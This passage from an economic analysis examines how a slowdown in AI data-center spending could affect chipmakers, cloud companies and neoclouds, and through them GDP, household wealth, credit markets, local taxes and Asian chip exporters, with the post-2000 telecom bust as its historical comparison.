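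Cloud companies could cut their orders sharply even while demand for computing power is still growing, if that growth slows. Suppose customers use 100 units this year and 150 next year, so cloud companies buy 50 units for next year. They expect customers to use 225 units the year after, so they plan to buy 75 more. If customers need only 180, the companies need to buy only 30, which is 40% fewer than the 50 they bought the year before.

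The result is worse if suppliers have already delivered all 75 units. The cloud companies then have 45 units to spare. If use grows by another 20%, customers need 36 more, so the cloud companies can go a year without expanding. In practice they would still buy some chips to replace old ones and to supply customers who insist on the newest models.

Weaker demand might not affect a neocloud with long contracts until a large customer failed or a contract came up for renewal. Then the neocloud would have to accept a lower rent while owing the same loan payments. Oracle would be especially exposed because it relies heavily on OpenAI.

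Chipmakers could keep reporting record sales for several quarters while they filled old orders, although their share prices would probably fall much sooner. Once those orders ran out, chipmakers could lose a larger share of their revenue than anyone else. Nvidia's guarantees and its stakes in customers would cost it money at the same time.

Hyperscalers would have more free cash flow, because they'd build less, but lower profits. The research firm Gartner estimates that $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending is at risk of a write-down (Dina, 2026, *AI infrastructure spending*). A company writes down an asset when it no longer expects to recover the value recorded in its accounts. The write-down reduces reported profit but uses no cash, because the company paid for the equipment earlier. A hyperscaler can usually absorb the loss, but a company with large debts can find it harder to get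 new loans or can breach the conditions of its existing ones.

### If power or permits run short

Builders may also have money and customers but nowhere to install the servers. In July 2026, New York became the first US state to halt construction of large new data centers, for one year. Masoni also cites Empirical's estimate that about 70% of US projects face some local opposition. TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) cites an April Bloomberg report that up to half of the US data centers planned for 2026 might be late or never open. That figure is an upper limit, and it combines delays with cancellations, which affect suppliers very differently.

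Besides permits, the obstacles include a lack of electricity and skilled workers, according to Giordano Albertazzi, who runs the equipment maker Vertiv (Thoelcke, 2026, *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*). Andrew Feldman, head of the chipmaker Cerebras, told an interviewer that some projects in Wyoming were flying in electricians from Denver, but he still considered money the biggest constraint.

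Builders and neoclouds would again be in trouble first, this time because they'd have to keep paying interest on sites that earn no rent. Delays are most expensive when the chips have already arrived. The hardware for one gigawatt costs about $30 billion, so if it will be useful for six years, each six months in storage wastes about $2.5 billion of its value.

Customers would postpone chip orders but might cancel few of them, since limited electricity would give them a strong reason to buy chips that do more work per watt. AI developers would run short of computing power and have to ration it or rent more at high prices. Hyperscalers would spend less than they had budgeted, as Microsoft expects to this year, so their free cash flow would improve for a while. Owners of data centers that already had power could raise rents.

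### Telling the causes apart

Lower capex forecasts alone can't tell investors which of these problems they are looking at. Rents and idle servers are more useful:

| Sign | Costlier finance | Weaker demand | Limits on power or permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent for chips | High | Falls, probably first on old chips and short contracts | High, especially at sites with power |
| Servers in working data centers | Busy | More stand idle | Busy |
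| New chips | Companies order fewer | Companies cancel orders | Some wait in storage |
| Contracts | Landlords ask for more money in advance | Customers demand discounts or don't renew | Start dates slip |
| Who cuts capex first | Neoclouds and other heavy borrowers | Any landlord with idle servers | Companies with late sites, whatever their credit |

In late 2026, most of the evidence pointed to more expensive financing and slow construction. Thoelcke reports that rents for CoreWeave's older chips rose 30% to 50% in one quarter, and that the company was largely sold out through 2027. Oracle had 97.9% of its AI processors in use and renewed expiring contracts at prices 20% higher. Both companies want investors to believe in a shortage, but customers did agree to pay those prices.

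Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts also blame financing, permits and construction problems, according to 蕃新聞's *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成 AI資料中心擴建腳步放緩* (2026). One of them, Mandeep Singh, said that nearly all the conditions that had favored rapid building until mid-2026 had since weakened. He included accelerating demand among those conditions, so the analysts may be less confident about it than the problems they blame suggest.

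A loss of funding can also reduce demand for computing power. Investors pay for part of OpenAI's computing power, for example. If they stopped, the companies that rent it to OpenAI would face lower demand, even if as many people as ever were using ChatGPT.

### The telecom collapse after 2000

The US telecom industry had a similar boom that began in 1997 and turned to bust in 2000. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) points out that forecasts from the time proved highly inaccurate. Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, the miles of fiber in long-distance networks grew about fivefold, and new equipment let each fiber carry about 100 times as much data. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew only about fourfold.

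Use of the industry's networks grew fourfold in four years, or 41% a year, even as the industry collapsed. Most of the extra capacity came from better equipment at the ends of each fiber. Software that gets more work out of existing AI chips could also create excess capacity, unless customers' use grows as fast.

The glut drove prices down. A ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 phone calls cost $12 million in 1999 and $1.8 million by 2001, according to Deseret News. A carrier would have needed to sell almost seven times as many lines to earn the same revenue. US carriers' revenue had peaked in 1998, but their capital spending didn't peak until 2000, after which they had to cut it, according to Lightwave's *Surviving the crunch in capital expenditures*.

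The Dallas Fed found that an index of equipment makers' share prices fell by 86% between March 2000 and September 2001. The fiber maker Corning laid off 12,000 workers, and JDS Uniphase, which made network components, lost $56 billion in a year, as the Berkeley Daily Planet (2002) reported. Most of that loss was a write-down of companies JDS Uniphase had bought with its own expensive shares, so it overstates how much cash the company lost.

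Lucent's revenue fell by 69% between 1999 and 2002. It also set aside $3.5 billion in two years for loans it didn't expect customers to repay, according to *Circular Financing* (Tunguz, 2025). The venture investor Eric Gonzales told CNN Money (2001) that suppliers had let start-ups lease equipment without checking their credit.

Tunguz counts 47 bankruptcies among local phone and internet carriers from 2000 to 2003. Funding for these companies fell from billions of dollars in January 2001 to nothing by April. AT&T bought some assets of one bankrupt carrier, NorthPoint, but didn't take on its customers, and about 90,000 businesses lost their service, according to Institutional Investor.

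Other companies later used much of the fiber. Global Crossing, which had built an international network, went bankrupt in January 2002 and agreed eight months later to sell the network to Asian investors, Datamation reports. Level 3, another carrier from the boom, bought Global Crossing in 2011. Much of the two companies' US network now belongs to Lumen, which announced $5 billion of new contracts in 2024 and attributed them to demand from AI. The optimists of the 1990s were right that people would need the fiber, but many of the original investors lost their money before that happened.

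### Where the comparison fails

A company can still sell fiber that has been in the ground for ten years, but AI chips lose much of their value over that time, even if they still work. Someone who bought an AI data center after a long glut would get mainly the building and its power connection, which make up about a third of the original cost.

But the short life of chips could also end a glut sooner. Suppose capacity is 100, demand is 60 and grows by 10% a year, and nobody adds capacity. If the existing capacity doesn't wear out, as is roughly true of fiber, the glut lasts more than five years. If a sixth of the original chips retire each year, demand catches up during the second year. A real AI glut would probably last longer than in this second case, because companies have bought most of their chips recently and few would be ready to retire.

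Today's data centers are also much busier than the fiber networks were. Oracle had nearly all its AI processors in use, while 95% of US fiber was idle in 2001, according to Deseret News. Telecom companies objected that such figures included "dark" fiber, which they had laid for future use and not yet connected to equipment. The analyst Nancee Ruzicka told the Berkeley Daily Planet that there wasn't enough connected capacity to meet demand.

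The telecom industry therefore had a reported shortage of usable capacity and a huge surplus of fiber at the same time. In AI, the capacity ordered for 2028 and later is most like dark fiber. High rents in 2026 are good evidence that customers want today's servers, but they don't show whether anyone will rent that later capacity.

Nvidia's customers are much stronger as a group than Lucent's were. The four largest hyperscalers generated $451 billion from their operations in 2024, by Tunguz's count, and could survive a few bad years. Neoclouds and some AI developers are more like the start-up carriers of the 1990s. But Nvidia depends on fewer buyers than Lucent did. Two customers provided 39% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, compared with 23% for Lucent's top two. If one of Nvidia's two delayed its purchases for a year, Nvidia could lose more sales than if several neoclouds failed.

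## What a slowdown in spending would do to the wider economy

If cloud companies ordered fewer chips, Nvidia's shareholders would lose money, but US GDP might hardly change at first, because factories in Asia make most of the hardware. Americans are more exposed through the stock market, which has risen along with AI spending, and through the loans that finance the data centers.

### Investment

GDP measures what a country produces. Statisticians estimate it by adding spending by consumers, businesses and governments to exports, then subtracting imports. When a company installs servers in Ohio, their full price counts as business investment. If the servers came from Taiwan, statisticians subtract the same amount as imports, because the servers weren't produced in the US. So if $100 billion of data-center spending includes $60 billion of imported equipment, it directly adds $40 billion to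 US GDP, and cancelling it would directly remove only that $40 billion.

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The bureau raised its third-quarter figure from 3.4%, mainly because investment and consumer spending were higher than first estimated. In the first estimate, investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4%, according to Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026). But the economist James Hamilton cautions in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that much of the AI spending went on imports, so its net contribution to GDP growth was more modest.

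The national accounts have no category for AI, so economists have to choose what to count, and their estimates of how much AI investment contributed to US growth in 2025 differ widely. Jason Furman of Harvard calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of the year. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis put AI-related investment at 39% of growth over the first nine months. Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, said AI investment had contributed "basically zero" over the whole year. Furman's figure includes equipment and software unrelated to AI and, unlike Hatzius's, doesn't subtract imports. It also covers six months of weak growth, which makes any contribution a larger share of the total.

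The four largest spenders plan to increase their capex by about $320 billion in 2026, or 1% of 2025 US GDP. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the US economy to grow by 2.3% in 2026. By a rough calculation, the extra capex would account for about 45% of that growth before subtracting imports, or about 18% if 60% of the extra spending goes on imports.

Even 18% may be too high for these four companies, because they build some data centers abroad and part of the increase pays for higher prices, which real GDP growth excludes. Prices for computers and related equipment rose at a rate of 13.1% in the third quarter (Baker, 2026, *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*). But the four companies' budgets leave out spending by Oracle and the neoclouds, and spending on power plants.

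GDP growth depends on the change in spending, so if capex stopped rising, AI's contribution of about 0.4 percentage points would disappear. If the four companies then cut capex by a quarter, they would spend about $180 billion less. Assuming the same import share, US production would fall by about $73 billion, or 0.2% of GDP. That drop would be noticeable but wouldn't cause a recession by itself.

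The direct effect could become larger. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the US will spend more than $10 trillion on data centers and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, or about 3.6% of GDP a year, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026). Cutting that spending by a quarter would directly reduce GDP by nearly 0.4%, again assuming that 60% of the spending goes to imports.

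### Household wealth

People spend more when their shares rise, because they feel richer or need to save less for retirement, and cut back when their shares fall. Baker thinks stock gains drove much of the third quarter's growth in consumption, which was first estimated at 3.8%. If so, AI has been supporting the economy through consumer spending as well as construction.

American savers depend heavily on a few companies. At the end of 2025, the ten largest made up about 40% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, and most of them were closely tied to AI. If those ten fell by 20% and every other share stayed the same, a fund tracking the index would lose 8%. SpaceX and Anthropic have sold shares to the public since then, which has probably increased ordinary investors' exposure.

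Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek estimated the effect on spending in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (2021). They compared US counties whose residents own a lot of stock with counties whose residents own little, and looked at what happened to local employment and pay when the market moved. They concluded that people spend about 3.2 cents more a year for each extra dollar of stock wealth. If losses work the same way in reverse:

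| Fall in household wealth | Fall in annual spending | Share of 2025 GDP |
|---|---|---|
| $5 trillion | $160 billion | 0.5% |
| $10 trillion | $320 billion | 1.0% |
| $20 trillion | $640 billion | 2.1% |

Even the smallest loss in the table would reduce spending by more than twice the $73 billion of US production lost in the capex example. GDP would fall by less than spending, because part of the cut would fall on imports. But people who lost their jobs would then spend less, which would reduce GDP further.

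Gita Gopinath, a Harvard economist and former deputy head of the IMF, estimated in *The Economist* in October 2025 that a crash like the one after 2000 would cost American households more than $20 trillion and investors outside the US more than $15 trillion. She thought the households' losses would reduce consumption growth by 3.5 percentage points and GDP growth by about two, before counting any fall in investment.

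The 3.2-cent figure is an average from earlier decades and may not apply to AI wealth. The richest tenth of Americans own nearly 90% of the shares held by households, and a billionaire who loses a tenth of a fortune may not spend any less. Some of the gains are also recent, so their owners may not have started spending them. A retired couple who have sold nothing since 2023 could lose a third of their portfolio and still have more than they did then. Changes in wealth also take up to two years to have their full effect on spending, which would give the Federal Reserve time to respond.

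According to *IMF：全球金融稳定面临三大风险，主权债收益率急剧上升* (后, 2026), the IMF expects a fall in share prices to reduce consumption and to hurt low-income households disproportionately. Few of those households own many shares, so they would suffer mostly if restaurants and shops cut workers' hours because richer customers stopped coming. The IMF doesn't expect households to cause a financial crisis, since their debts have fallen and their net worth has risen in recent years.

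### Credit

A neocloud's default would first hurt its lenders. One might be a private credit fund that raised money from a life insurer and borrowed more from a bank. When the fund writes down the loan, the insurer's investment loses value and the bank may refuse to lend the fund any more. The fund then has less money to lend to businesses outside AI, such as a chain of dental clinics.

The IMF tried to measure how closely AI companies' finances depend on one another by reviewing 14 circular deals made since 2023 (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*). The deals exchanged about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments. If one important company in these deals got into trouble, the others would expect less revenue and the debt would lose value.

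If the assets bought with the $950 billion lost 40% of their value, the loss would be $380 billion. If shareholders took the first losses in every deal, they would lose their entire $300 billion and lenders would lose the other $80 billion, about 12% of what they were owed. Actual losses would be spread less evenly, so a lender to the weakest project could lose most of its money while a lender to the strongest lost nothing.

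Vamvakidis and Wu also warn that investors have been borrowing to buy AI shares. An investor who buys $100 of shares with $50 of borrowed money has only $20 of their own money left after a 30% fall. To get the debt back down to half the value of the shares, the investor has to sell $30 of them, which pushes prices down further for everybody else.

Banks look fairly safe. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies and related borrowers. A 5% loss on that would be $50 billion, about two months of US banks' profits in 2025. The IMF tested banks worldwide against a scenario that combined an energy shock, higher inflation and bond yields, and an AI-led fall in markets. It found that banks as a whole would withstand it, but that a substantial group of weak banks would be in trouble.

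The IMF is more worried about insurers and pension funds, because they have bought more assets that they can't sell quickly. Suppose an insurer holds $70 billion of ordinary bonds and $30 billion of private loans, some of them to data centers. If its customers withdraw $20 billion, it has to sell bonds, because it can't quickly sell the loans at a reasonable price. Private loans then make up 37.5% of its remaining assets, up from 30%, and the sale pushes down the price of bonds from companies that may have no part in AI spending.

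*IMF Warns That AI Bubble Could Take Down the Entire World Economy* (Landymore, 2026) makes the danger sound more certain than the IMF does. The IMF thinks an AI correction need not threaten financial stability unless weaknesses elsewhere in the financial system amplify it. Those weaknesses are hard to measure. The Bank of England estimates exposure to hyperscalers at $4 trillion, but that total doesn't show which insurers hold the worst loans.

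### Jobs, local taxes and electricity

A data center needs far more people to build it than to run it. Meta expected Hyperion to have about 5,000 construction workers at the peak of construction and about 500 permanent staff. If companies stopped starting new sites, electricians would finish the current ones and have no new ones to move to. Towns with large sites could lose several thousand jobs even if every data center stayed open.

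Many of those workers could find jobs elsewhere. Baker reports that businesses in several parts of the country can't get construction workers, and that investment in structures other than data centers has been falling since the start of 2025. But a house builder in Phoenix can't immediately hire an electrician in rural Louisiana, and needs a buyer for the house before hiring anybody.

Local governments could lose revenue more quickly than they expect. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers, gets nearly half of its property tax revenue from them. Part of that revenue comes from a tax on the computers inside. Suppose a county assesses new servers at 50% of their cost, lowers the assessment by ten percentage points a year until it reaches 10%, and taxes the assessed value at 4%. An owner who has $1 billion of servers and replaces a fifth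 of them every year pays $12 million a year. If the owner stops replacing them, the bill falls to $4 million within four years, even though the building is still full of running servers.

Power plants can outlast the contracts with the data centers they were built to serve. In 2025, Louisiana regulators approved three gas plants largely to serve Hyperion, Meta's data center. Meta's contract with the utility, Entergy, runs for 15 years, but gas plants usually operate for 30 or more. If plants like these cost $3 billion and the utility recovered the money evenly over 30 years, it would still have $1.5 billion to recover when the contract ended. Unless Meta stayed or another large customer arrived, households and other businesses could have to pay much of that.

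Ohio has tried to prevent this. Since 2025, large new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio have had to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, whether or not they use it. After regulators approved the rule, requests for new connections fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. A utility that had built for all 30 would have been in serious trouble. The rule works only while the customer is solvent, so utilities also ask for deposits or guarantees.

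### Chip exporters in Asia

A drop in imports would limit the fall in US GDP but reduce other countries' exports. If American companies canceled $100 billion of data-center spending, including $60 billion of imports, the direct loss would be larger abroad than at home. It would also fall on smaller economies. If South Korea supplied a third of those imports, it would lose $20 billion of sales, equal to about 1% of its GDP.

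South Korea's exports in September 2026 were more than 80% higher than a year earlier, and Japan's were about a fifth higher, 凤凰网 reports. This boom has hidden weak consumption in several Asian countries. If South Korea's exports returned to their September 2025 level, they would fall by about 44%.

These exporters rely heavily on the US and China, which account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment, according to Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*. World growth also depends on fewer economies. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that 32 now produce 95% of it, down from 54 in April. The strongest of them sell AI hardware and don't rely heavily on imported energy.

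A slump would come at a bad time. War in the Middle East has kept oil above $100 a barrel, and AI investment has offset much of the damage to world growth (Lawder, 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*). IMF head Kristalina Georgieva credits AI investment with keeping global growth at around 3%, with large benefits for Asian hardware suppliers (Shalal and Wee, 2026, *AI investment keeps global growth around 3%, with major Asia benefits*). South Korea, for example, imports nearly all its oil and would still have to pay the higher energy bill after losing the chip sales that help cover it. A poor country that imports oil and sells no chips would lose less directly, but it has gained little from the boom and would have less to spend on limiting the damage.

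How long the damage lasts would depend partly on what else the factories can make. Phone and car makers also need memory chips and have been paying high prices for them. A line that packages advanced AI processors has fewer other uses.

### Official and academic scenarios

The IMF published three scenarios for AI in October 2026. In the best, AI raises productivity and growth is strong without much inflation. In another, AI works but suppliers can't keep up, so inflation and interest rates rise before the benefits arrive. In the worst, AI disappoints or AI companies earn much less than investors expected, so US investment and Asian exports fall, share prices plunge and the dollar weakens.

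| Scenario | Assumptions | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, January 2026 | Moderate fall in AI share prices; tighter credit | About 0.4 percentage points of global growth |
| IMF, October 2026 | AI or its profits disappoint; investment, exports and share prices fall sharply | Up to 1.3 percentage points of global growth in 2028 |
| Gopinath, October 2025 | US shares fall as far as they did after 2000 | About two percentage points of US growth, before any fall in investment |

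The January figure is from *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, and the October scenarios are from 凤凰网's account of a Wall Street Journal report. The October loss is about three times as large mostly because the IMF assumed a worse event. This doesn't mean it considers a crash three times as likely. The IMF stressed that the scenarios were not forecasts and didn't rank them by probability.

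World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so 1.3% of it is about $1.6 trillion, more than twice what the four largest spenders plan to invest in 2026. Even if they stopped building completely, the lost spending on construction and equipment wouldn't account for a loss that large. The worst scenario therefore depends heavily on share prices, credit and confidence, which are the hardest parts to predict. Economists have to guess how frightened investors would be, whereas they can estimate fairly well how cancelled chip orders would affect factories.

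The world economy could probably absorb slower growth in AI capital spending without much difficulty if the energy crisis eases on schedule. The IMF's main forecast already assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate, and it still shows global growth rising from 3.1% in 2026 to 3.4% in 2027, according to Kurtenbach. That forecast also assumes that oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz resume by March.

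### The case for a mild outcome

The largest buyers of AI chips are some of the richest companies in history. According to 凤凰网, Atsi Sheth, chief credit officer at the rating agency Moody's, said the large hyperscalers entered this cycle with plenty of cash. They could stop building for two years and still pay their staff and bondholders. The 2008 crisis, by contrast, centered on borrowers in a weaker position: households that couldn't keep up with their mortgages and banks that had financed long-term assets with overnight loans.

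Less AI spending would also free money and workers for other industries. Home building fell at a rate of 3.3% in the third quarter, which Rainey attributes to data centers crowding it out. The interest rate on ten-year US government debt has risen by about one percentage point over the past year. Baker says most people blame AI borrowing, but he isn't sure they are right. He suggests investors may expect the Fed to keep its rates higher. If AI borrowing is the cause, a slump in AI spending would lower mortgage rates. Home building is about 4% of US GDP, so it would have to grow by about 5% to make up for the 0.2% of GDP that would be lost if the four companies cut capex by a quarter.

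Furman made a similar point about his own 92% figure. He thought that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, and the resulting growth in other parts of the economy would have been perhaps half as much as the boom produced.

The recession of 2001 supports the optimists up to a point. The Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% that year, and the recession lasted only eight months despite the collapse of internet and telecom shares. But US employment didn't return to its earlier peak until 2005. Deep rate cuts may also be riskier now than they were in 2001. Xinhua reports that the IMF doesn't expect underlying US inflation to return to 2% until the middle of 2028.

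Surplus computing power would help its users. Owners would rather rent out idle servers cheaply than switch them off, so a biotech company or a university could get computing time at a price too low to have justified building the site. Carriers that bought fiber from bankrupt telecom companies got a similar bargain. Low prices would attract many new users if companies had built too much capacity for tools that people find useful, but not if the tools had disappointed.

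AI companies could also lose money even if AI succeeds. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026) points out that stronger competition could reduce profits, investment and share prices even if AI makes workers more productive. Suppose AI saves businesses $500 billion a year. If developers can charge $400 billion for it, their shareholders get most of the benefit, but if competition cuts the price to $100 billion, their customers get most of it. The economy has the same tools in both cases, but shareholders take their losses at once, while businesses need years to reorganize their work around AI, so there could be a recession in the meantime.

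The mild outcome is most plausible if a lack of power or building permits causes the slowdown, because companies would mostly spend the money later. If investors stop believing in AI profits, it is least plausible, because share prices, private credit and Asian exports would fall together. Georgieva expects some turbulence even if AI eventually brings the expected benefits, because people tend to expect too much from a new technology at first. In October she told finance ministers that a slowdown in the industry "would be felt across the world", according to AFP's *Leaders weigh 'huge benefit', risks of AI for global economy* (2026).

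### Would governments rescue anyone?

Governments rescue companies for two reasons. One is that a failure would bring down other financial firms. In September 2008, the Federal Reserve lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG, which had promised to cover banks' losses on mortgage investments and couldn't pay. The other is that a company makes something the country wants to keep. That was much of the reason the US government spent about $80 billion on the car industry during the same crisis, and it is why the government took a stake of nearly 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, although Intel wasn't about to fail.

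An AI developer has a weak claim to a bailout on the ground that its failure would damage the wider economy. OpenAI takes no deposits, and if it went bankrupt, a court could keep its servers running while creditors argued over ownership. Lenders to its landlords would lose money, but the government could help a bank or insurer that was in danger without bailing out OpenAI. White House adviser David Sacks promised in 2025 that there would be no federal bailout, but that promise would be much harder to keep if several developers and their suppliers were in trouble at once.

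Nvidia's guarantees are slightly like AIG's, because lenders to landlords are relying on Nvidia's promise to cover somebody else's default. But AIG had to hand over cash as soon as the investments it had insured lost value. Nvidia would owe money under its Ohio guarantee only after a default, and it has large profits to pay with.

The law makes it harder to rescue a single company than it was in 2008. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve can make emergency loans only through programs open to many borrowers, and it can't use one to save a particular company from bankruptcy. It can still support many companies at once, as it did in 2020, when it bought the bonds of hundreds of companies, including Apple, to keep credit flowing during the pandemic. A similar program would help solvent hyperscalers and utilities, and it would ease the pressure on their weaker partners without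 targeting any of them.

Some savers are protected almost automatically. State guarantee funds cover life insurance customers up to a limit if their insurer fails, and a federal agency insures many company pensions. Neither protects the firm's shareholders, who can lose everything.

The strategic argument is stronger for chipmakers and the most capable AI developers, since the US government regards AI as a contest with China. But the government could keep the models, engineers and data centers it wants without protecting the people who financed them. It could sign large contracts with a struggling developer, lend it money in return for shares, or arrange its sale to a richer rival such as Microsoft. In such a sale, shareholders would probably lose most of their money, and lenders might lose some of theirs. A lender who accepts a low interest rate today because the government considers AI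 important may be overlooking the possibility that the government would save the technology without ensuring that the loan is repaid.
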